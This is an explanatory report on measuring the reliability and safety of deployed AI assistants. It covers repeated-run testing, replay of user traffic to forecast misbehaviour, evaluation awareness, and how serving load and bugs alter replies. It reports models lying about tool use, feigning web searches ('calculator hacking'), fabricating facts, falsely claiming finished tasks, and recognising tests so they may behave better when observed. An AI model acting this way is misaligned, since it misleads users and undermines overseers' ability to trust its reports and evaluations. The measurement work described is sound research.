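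Testing also takes less time when testers can try inputs faster than the system receives them in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, could be tested to their one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days. This exception was of little use to them because flight computers already process ten or more inputs a second. A customer-service assistant can be tested faster than it is used, because the airline can run many copies at once and send them 3 million test conversations without waiting 15 months for as many customers.

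Someone still has to decide whether each reply is right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They think confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment and the grader are trustworthy. If a grader wrongly fails one good reply in 1,000, a test of 3 million conversations will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. A grader that never recognises a certain kind of failure will miss it however many conversations are tested.

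Littlewood and Strigini meant to show how much evidence each reliability claim needs, and they also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no one could prove reliability. What is feasible depends on the system and the budget. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether, and others have defended certifying systems without proof of reliability because such proof is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people still have to judge how likely a certified system is to fail, and that probability is the natural way to express that judgment.

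A more practical response is to avoid needing such high reliability. In 1993, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. The airline could likewise use a simple program to block any refund above the fare paid. The airline would then not have to prove that the language model never promises such a refund, but it would have to test the program.

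### Repeated runs of the same task

Because a language model's output varies, running one task many times reveals failures that a single run would probably miss. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this with τ-bench called pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test ten attempts and keep one that works, but a passenger using an airline's AI agent needs the one attempt she gets to be right.

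If an agent succeeds on c out of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, and pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the ten runs include at least one success.

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose agents A and B both have a pass rate of 80%, but A always completes the same 80% of its tasks and never completes the rest, while B has an 80% chance on every task. A's pass^8 is 80%, while B's is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The airline could hand the tasks A never completes to human staff, but it would not know in advance which of B's conversations will go wrong.

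Researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), on training agents to use tools, reports pass^k, and *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary pass rate. A would score 1 on that ratio and B would score 0.64. Only the wording of the conversation changes between τ-bench runs, so a high pass^k shows that an agent is consistent across versions of a conversation, but not that it is consistent under heavy load.

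*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests safety by giving models the same prompts repeatedly. The method, APST, borrows from the stress tests that electronics engineers use to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 50 and 20 times at two higher temperatures. Another language model labelled the replies. A reply counted as a failure if it was harmful, incoherent or not a clear refusal of a harmful request.

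The failure probability then gives a forecast:

expected failures = number of queries × failure probability

Two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on a conventional test with three runs per prompt. With 100 runs, their failure probabilities were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models.

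The number of runs can't explain most of this gap, because averaging three runs per prompt instead of 100 makes a score less precise but not systematically higher. Scoring explains part of it, since the conventional test gave half marks to replies that didn't clearly refuse, while APST counted them as full failures. But applying the conventional marks to the labels from the 100 runs gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92, still well below the originals, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

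The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful replies count, Gemma fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding replies that don't clearly refuse raises the ratio to about eleven, and adding incoherent ones, which came mostly from GPT-OSS, lowers it to 2.5. The forecast also holds only if its 100,000 queries resemble the 90 test prompts rather than ordinary traffic.

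Repeating prompts is cheap. Broadwater estimates that running 225 prompts 50 times each would cost $0.95, compared with $0.06 for three runs each, and found that estimates changed little beyond 20 to 50 runs. More runs measure the failure rate on the chosen prompts more precisely, but they can't replace new prompts, because replies to the same prompt are related. If the correlation among the 100 replies to each prompt were 0.5, each model's 9,000 replies would provide only as much evidence about requests in general as about 178 independent replies.

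### Failures that arrive together

Broadwater's formula gives the expected number of failures but not when they will happen. Suppose the airline's assistant handles 2.4 million requests a year and fails on 0.1% of them, or 2,400. Its yearly pass rate is 99.9% regardless of when those failures happen. If they are spread evenly, there are six or seven a day, and human staff who can fix 50 bookings a day will correct them all before anyone misses a flight. If all 2,400 come in one hour when the booking database is down, the same staff will need 48 days.

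Clustered failures aren't always worse than scattered ones. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini thought that rare, long outages were probably less dangerous than frequent, short ones. They suggested looking at the rate of incidents as well as total time out of service. Which pattern does more harm depends on how people recover from a failure, which can't be determined from the pass rate or the expected number of failures.

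Clustered failures are also harder to find. Broadwater treats each reply as an independent trial but acknowledges that shared problems in the service could make failures correlated, which would make the estimates look more precise than they are. If the airline runs all 1,000 test conversations on one quiet afternoon, they count as roughly one test for any failure that depends on the state of the service.

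To learn about such failures from ordinary operation, the team has to count hours instead of conversations. If it tests the assistant in 300 randomly chosen hours and finds no bad ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound on bad hours of about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. Lowering that bound to one hour a year would take about 26,000 tested hours with no bad ones, or three years of testing every hour.

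## Testing on replayed user traffic

The developer of a popular chatbot can use any user message in its logs as a test item. In traffic replay, a team gives a new model the openings of past conversations and examines its replies. The openings roughly match the proportions of real use, and the team can replay hundreds of thousands of them without writing any. OpenAI published a detailed study of one version, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

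### How Deployment Simulation works

The method forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
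3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000 for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

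Suppose an airline customer wrote three messages about a lost bag, and the third is sampled. The new model receives the first two exchanges and the third message, and writes one reply. The test doesn't show how the customer would have responded to that reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly ways of misleading or failing the user, such as inventing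 the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model was released. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

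Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One was an existing OpenAI test of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

The difficult prompts covered nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the six cases the difficult prompts missed involved extremist content, where the test recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was correct in eight and the difficult prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance. Only four of the 13 large changes were for GPT-5.4, the model with blind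 forecasts, and replay predicted all four correctly while the difficult prompts predicted two.

Replay can also forecast the rate itself. The median error across the three releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the study. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts were off by much more. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

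| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, replay accurately predicted that lies about tools would triple. The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast implied that GPT-5.4 would do this much less often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did it three times as often as GPT-5.2 and 21 times as often as forecast. A developer who relied on this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

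The researchers had also registered the claim that replay would predict rates better than assuming no change, but the results did not support it. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, partly because many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI reasonably considers the large changes the most important ones to get right, but a team deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change. If replay predicts a sharp rise, the team has to judge whether the rise is real or caused by a fault in the simulation.

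Replay gave a better estimate than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories. This result narrowly reached statistical significance, but Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulated release of that model. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) occurred at a rate of about 3 or more per 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything with at least ten examples in the sample. They acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

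### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates to compare, and the error splits into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (rate on old traffic / rate on own traffic) × (rate on own traffic / observed rate)

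The "rate on old traffic" is the forecast, which comes from GPT-5.4 replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. Each factor measures one source of error and equals 1 when that error is absent. The first measures the traffic-mix error, since only the conversations differ, and the second measures the environment error, since only the surrounding software differs.

Suppose the replay gives 10 failures per 100,000 on old traffic and 20 on the model's own traffic, and the observed rate is 60. Using the old traffic mix halved the forecast, and the replay environment cut it to a third, so the forecast is a sixth of the observed rate. If the observed rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have looked accurate.

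The largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking, seem to have come mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves users, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But it also means that the same model can misbehave at very different rates on similar requests, depending on the system around it, and a test that matches only the requests can miss the difference.

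Using the newest conversations available might reduce traffic-mix error. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, so the traffic may not explain all of the variation.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions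 of network services.

A GPT-5.4 judge then had to pick the real ending to each task from a real and a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in the simulation were also close to those in its real use, which matters more because endings that look real could still contain too few failures.

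OpenAI still uses replay in its release process. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content, and warned that the estimates reflect one point in time. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

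### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of replay over invented test items is that real conversations don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first reports to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that speculated during a task that someone had inserted a sentence as a joke or to check its attention. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some behaviour tests.

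To measure it, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

| Source of the conversations | Detector answers "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
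|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of coding, math and question answering | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

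These figures show that traditional tests contain plenty of clues, but not that the model always notices them, because the detector read each conversation from outside and was asked a direct question. In the replayed traffic, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun, so the figures also don't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

By contrast, a model's written reasoning can undercount how often it recognises a test, because the model may not mention it. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats statements that recognise a test as a lower bound on actual recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier trained on internal activity to study six open models. In all six, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

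The problem may be growing. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra produced references to being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also reports that this led Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, to doubt the value of its own tests.

Rare and severe conditions are particularly hard to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details are. Replay can't solve this because there are no real conversations of that kind to replay. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) hints that attacks are also hard to disguise. The model mentioned testing about as often in safety tests as in real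 use, except in the test of attempts to break its safeguards.

### Rare conditions that replay misses

The main study excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, OpenAI's own employees, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. It also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If the airline's assistant ran on one of these models through the API, none of its conversations would have been in the sample. The sample would also have missed a customer's ChatGPT message with forty pages of old emails attached. Attackers have a reason to keep their conversations out of OpenAI's data, so the sample may contain too few of them, though the study doesn't measure this.

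Even complete logs would contain few examples of very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten a day. In its announcement, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It recommends red teaming and other targeted tests for such risks, with replay as an addition.

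Replaying more traffic can't fill the gaps that come from using old conversations. If the airline's new assistant can rebook whole groups and the old one could not, the logs contain few requests to rebook a school trip and none of the follow-up messages. An attacker who wants a false refund rewords the request after each refusal, but the replay contains only the wordings they tried on the old model, and it ends after one reply from the new one.

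Replay covers long conversations somewhat better, because an opening can include many earlier exchanges. These conversations appear in the test in proportion to how often users reach that length. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so if the new model tends to go wrong gradually over a hundred messages, having it write only the final reply may not reveal the problem.

Replaying logs recreates only part of heavy load. If the airline replayed conversations from the day of the storm, the new model would get the right questions but answer them on an uncrowded server. Its database would also be fast unless the team simulated that day's tool failures.

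The check after release can't reveal every gap either, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate. If the grader always misses a certain kind of failure, both rates will be too low and will still agree. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also uses the model's reasoning, for example to check whether the model made a claim it had identified as false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make such grading less reliable.

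### Replaying rare conditions more often

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for rare failures but have not yet built it into the method. They would replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct for the oversampling by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real use.

Suppose a program marks 1% of the airline's old conversations as risky. The team replays 50,000 risky conversations and 50,000 others, and finds 100 failures, all in the risky group. The failure rate in that group is 0.2%, so the estimate for all traffic is 1% of 0.2%, or 1 in 50,000. Dividing the 100 failures by all 100,000 replays would give 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times too high. A random sample of 100,000 would have included only about 1,000 risky conversations and probably about two failures, too few for a useful estimate.

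The estimate is weakest for the group that looked safe. Even after 50,000 replays without a failure, the failure rate in that group could be as high as 0.006% by the rule of three, three times the estimate for all traffic. The estimate therefore depends on how accurately a program marks conversations as risky, and such a program will tend to miss failures unlike those people have seen before. Importance sampling, a related method, gives each conversation its own weight but also depends on knowing roughly which conversations are likely to fail.

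OpenAI has announced a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick the most useful conversations for safety tests. This selection can make failures easier to find, but testers can calculate a failure rate from it only after a correction like the one above. Williams and colleagues add that no reweighting of old conversations will be enough if the failures come from a new ability that those conversations don't use.

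### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats without their names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use.

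Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

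In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. When they replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original chats predate the model by more than a year. But the margin of error has to be a factor of about 11 to cover 95% of predictions. An outside auditor could use such predictions to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check whether a developer has met a precise target.

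The errors were about 37 times larger in six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat is of little use for testing these categories because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. A public collection of long conversations in which models use tools would probably help more than a larger number of short chats.

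Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged 10,000 replies from each model. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to draw out deception and other severe misbehaviour. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The judge may favour OpenAI's models, though another OpenAI model used as the judge produced nearly the same ranking.

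Results from everyday chats agree surprisingly closely with those from Petri, a test for severe misbehaviour. Everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also produces severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. They don't know which explanation is right. If the cautious one is, a good overall Petri score could still be a poor guide to how often severe failures happen.

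## How heavy load changes a model service

Replaying conversations from the storm reproduces what customers asked, but not the state of the service that answered them. In that service, a message passes through a queue, a router and usually a safety filter, and the model processes it together with other people's requests. Heavy load can change what happens at each of these points.

### The path of a request

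Suppose the storm has cancelled a passenger's flight, and she asks the airline's assistant to put her on the next one. Services differ, but a typical one handles her message in six steps:

1. The message joins a queue. On a quiet afternoon it waits a few milliseconds. During the storm it may wait longer than the website allows, so she sees an error, or she presses "send" again and adds a second request to the queue.
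2. A router picks a server. If the usual servers are full, it may pick one with different chips or software, or pass the message to a smaller fallback model.
3. The server adds her request to a batch, a group of requests that it processes together because this is much cheaper than handling them singly. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are writing.
4. The model generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An operator short of capacity, perhaps because some prompts draw out very long replies, may lower the maximum length. Her reply could then stop just before the sentence that tells her the new booking isn't final.
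5. A safety filter, often a second model, checks the reply. If the filter is overloaded too and doesn't finish in time, the service must either block the reply or let it through unchecked.
6. The reply goes back to the website, which may have stopped waiting for it.

The operator determines much of this in advance by setting time limits, choosing a fallback model and deciding what happens when the filter times out. The filter setting can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Say the model alone gives a harmful reply to 20% of attacks and the filter catches 95% of those replies, so 1% of attacks succeed on a quiet day. If the filter times out on 30% of requests during the storm and the service lets those replies through, the success rate rises to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7%. If the service blocks them instead, attacks succeed less often than usual, but 30% of stranded passengers get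 no answer.

### Why the batch can change the answer

The batch can affect a reply even when nothing times out. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, the same message often gets different replies because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

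A language model adds up thousands of numbers for every token. The programs that do this on the chip, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the batch size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do the whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so a kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add up the parts. That changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the result.

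*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason commercial models give varying replies at temperature 0. It rejects the more common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will normally give the same replies. But batch size depends partly on how many requests other customers send, which a customer can't control.

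The last digits usually don't change which token the model picks, because one token is far ahead of the rest. They can when two tokens are close. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a model choosing between "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another, so the model continued from a different word on each.

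Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so replies can differ without being worse.

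All 1,000 replies were identical when the kernels added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, these batch-invariant kernels initially raised the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17% in their main tests.

### Effects on accuracy and refusals

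Xin and colleagues also ran the published test that comes closest to comparing answers under different loads. They gave two open models the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark three times: eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once, which overloaded the server. These are the results with ordinary kernels.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8 at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
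| Accuracy, 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Accuracy, all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |
| Problems where the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |

Under overload, the wording of the answers changed on 60% of problems for one model and 37% for the other, but neither model became noticeably less accurate at maths. However, the test set no limit on waiting time, so a correct answer counted no matter how long the problem had waited in the queue.

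Some of those 49 changed answers would probably have appeared without any change in load. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small open model on 3,380 items from five benchmarks, then ran it again with the items in a different order. Reordering alone changed 29% of the texts and switched 1.72% of the results between right and wrong. Lowering the maximum batch from 128 requests to 16 changed 1.47% of results, no more than reordering did. Accuracy stayed within one point throughout, and neither change altered any tokens when the model used batch-invariant kernels.

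Results changed most often when answers were long. Settings that should make no difference changed between 4.5% and 6.5% of results on a set of 500 harder maths problems, which can need thousands of tokens, and at most 0.41% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. An agent working through a long task may therefore vary more than these averages suggest, but Rane did not test agents.

Prefix caching lets a server reuse its work on an earlier request that began with the same text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that caching changed about half of the generated texts and turned 1.1% to 2.0% of answers from right to wrong, while average accuracy hardly changed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found slight shifts in GSM8K scores when two common server programs handled requests in batches of four. The choice of program mattered more than batching for a small version of DeepSeek R1,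 which scored 74.1% with one program and 78.4% to 78.6% with three others. A router that sends overflow traffic to servers with different software could therefore change quality more than batching does.

Yuan and colleagues report a much larger spread on a small set of competition problems, where the accuracy of the same small DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 set-ups. On the set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The set-ups differed in the type and number of chips as well as batch size, so these results don't isolate the effect of load.

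A changed refusal could be more serious than a changed maths answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave three small models the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32. An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary questions, suggesting that batching especially harmed safety. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine, as most of the others were refusals worded differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

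The pattern also failed to hold in a larger study of 15 models. Safety results changed about as often as other results, at rates from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model. There were 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. These rates come from automatic scoring, so they may be too high for the same reason as before. In a third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe replies. This result justifies further study, but the test could detect only an overall effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

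For the airline, batch effects look like a little extra randomness. One passenger may get a wrong answer that she would have avoided a minute later, but another gets a right one, so the failure rate barely changes. A fault in the service, however, can shift quality consistently in one direction.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of some replies from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains them in unusual detail.

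The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's router sent some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers being prepared for conversations of up to a million tokens, which made the replies worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers (load balancing), which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-conversation servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

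The router also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so people who got one bad reply were likely to get more. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Customers of Amazon's and Google's cloud services were much less affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

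On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's TPU chips, and they occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

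The third bug affected the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find the most likely next tokens. New code, deployed on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), removed an older workaround that had masked a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The method then sometimes dropped the most likely token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It later switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

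Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. It says these evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, and the symptoms differed across platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. *Model output quality* (2025), a post on Anthropic's status page, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

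An average pass rate would have been a poor way to detect the misrouting in any case. If misrouted requests had failed 20 percentage points more often than others, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.16 points. Misrouting 16% would have lowered it by 3.2 points, which a test of a few thousand items could detect if the items went through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

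Many users suspect that AI companies quietly serve a worse model at busy times. Anthropic denies doing this: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't check this, but nothing in the postmortem contradicts it. The statement covers only deliberate choices, though, and bugs can make quality depend on load without anyone intending it. The load-balancing change multiplied the reach of the first bug by 20, and the third bug depended on batch size. The postmortem doesn't report how much worse the affected replies were or whether they were more common in busy hours.

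### Separate benchmarks for speed and accuracy

The industry tests the speed of model services thoroughly, but mostly measures speed and accuracy in separate runs. The best-known example is MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submitting results for their hardware and software must file a performance run and an accuracy run for each scenario.

In the offline scenario, the system gets all the requests at once and processes them as fast as it can. In the server scenario, which Red Hat describes from its own participation, requests arrive at random times at a chosen average rate, and the system must keep both the wait for the first token and the time per later token within limits. The accuracy run checks that the speed doesn't come from a badly degraded model. For one large Llama model, MLCommons sets the accuracy threshold at 99% of a reference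 score.

When speed and accuracy are tested in separate runs, it is unclear whether the answers given during the speed test were as good as those in the accuracy test. MLCommons (2026) partly addressed this problem for a newer benchmark that uses different datasets for the two runs, by adding a compliance test that verifies accuracy while the system runs in performance mode.

The Llama 2 70B benchmark still does not test overload. MLCommons notes in its instructions that the highest usable rate in the server scenario is usually about 80% of the offline rate and sometimes below 50%. If a company sets the rate higher, the system misses the time limits and the run is invalid, so a valid result describes a system at a load it can handle. This makes sense for comparing hardware, but the airline can't use the result to predict how its system will perform in the hour after the storm. The overall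 accuracy threshold is also a poor check on individual items, since a system can reach the same score with different answers right.

There is little published evidence on quality under heavy load. The tests by Xin, Rane, Kadadekar and their colleagues used small and medium-sized open models on a few chips, mostly with benchmark questions. They were designed to isolate the effects of batching and similar settings, and did not measure what happens when a filter times out or a fallback model takes over. Anthropic's account covers a real commercial service but gives no failure rates. These sources don't show how much worse a commercial assistant becomes at 120% of its capacity, or whether the replies that do arrive become worse at all.

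### A joint test of load and quality

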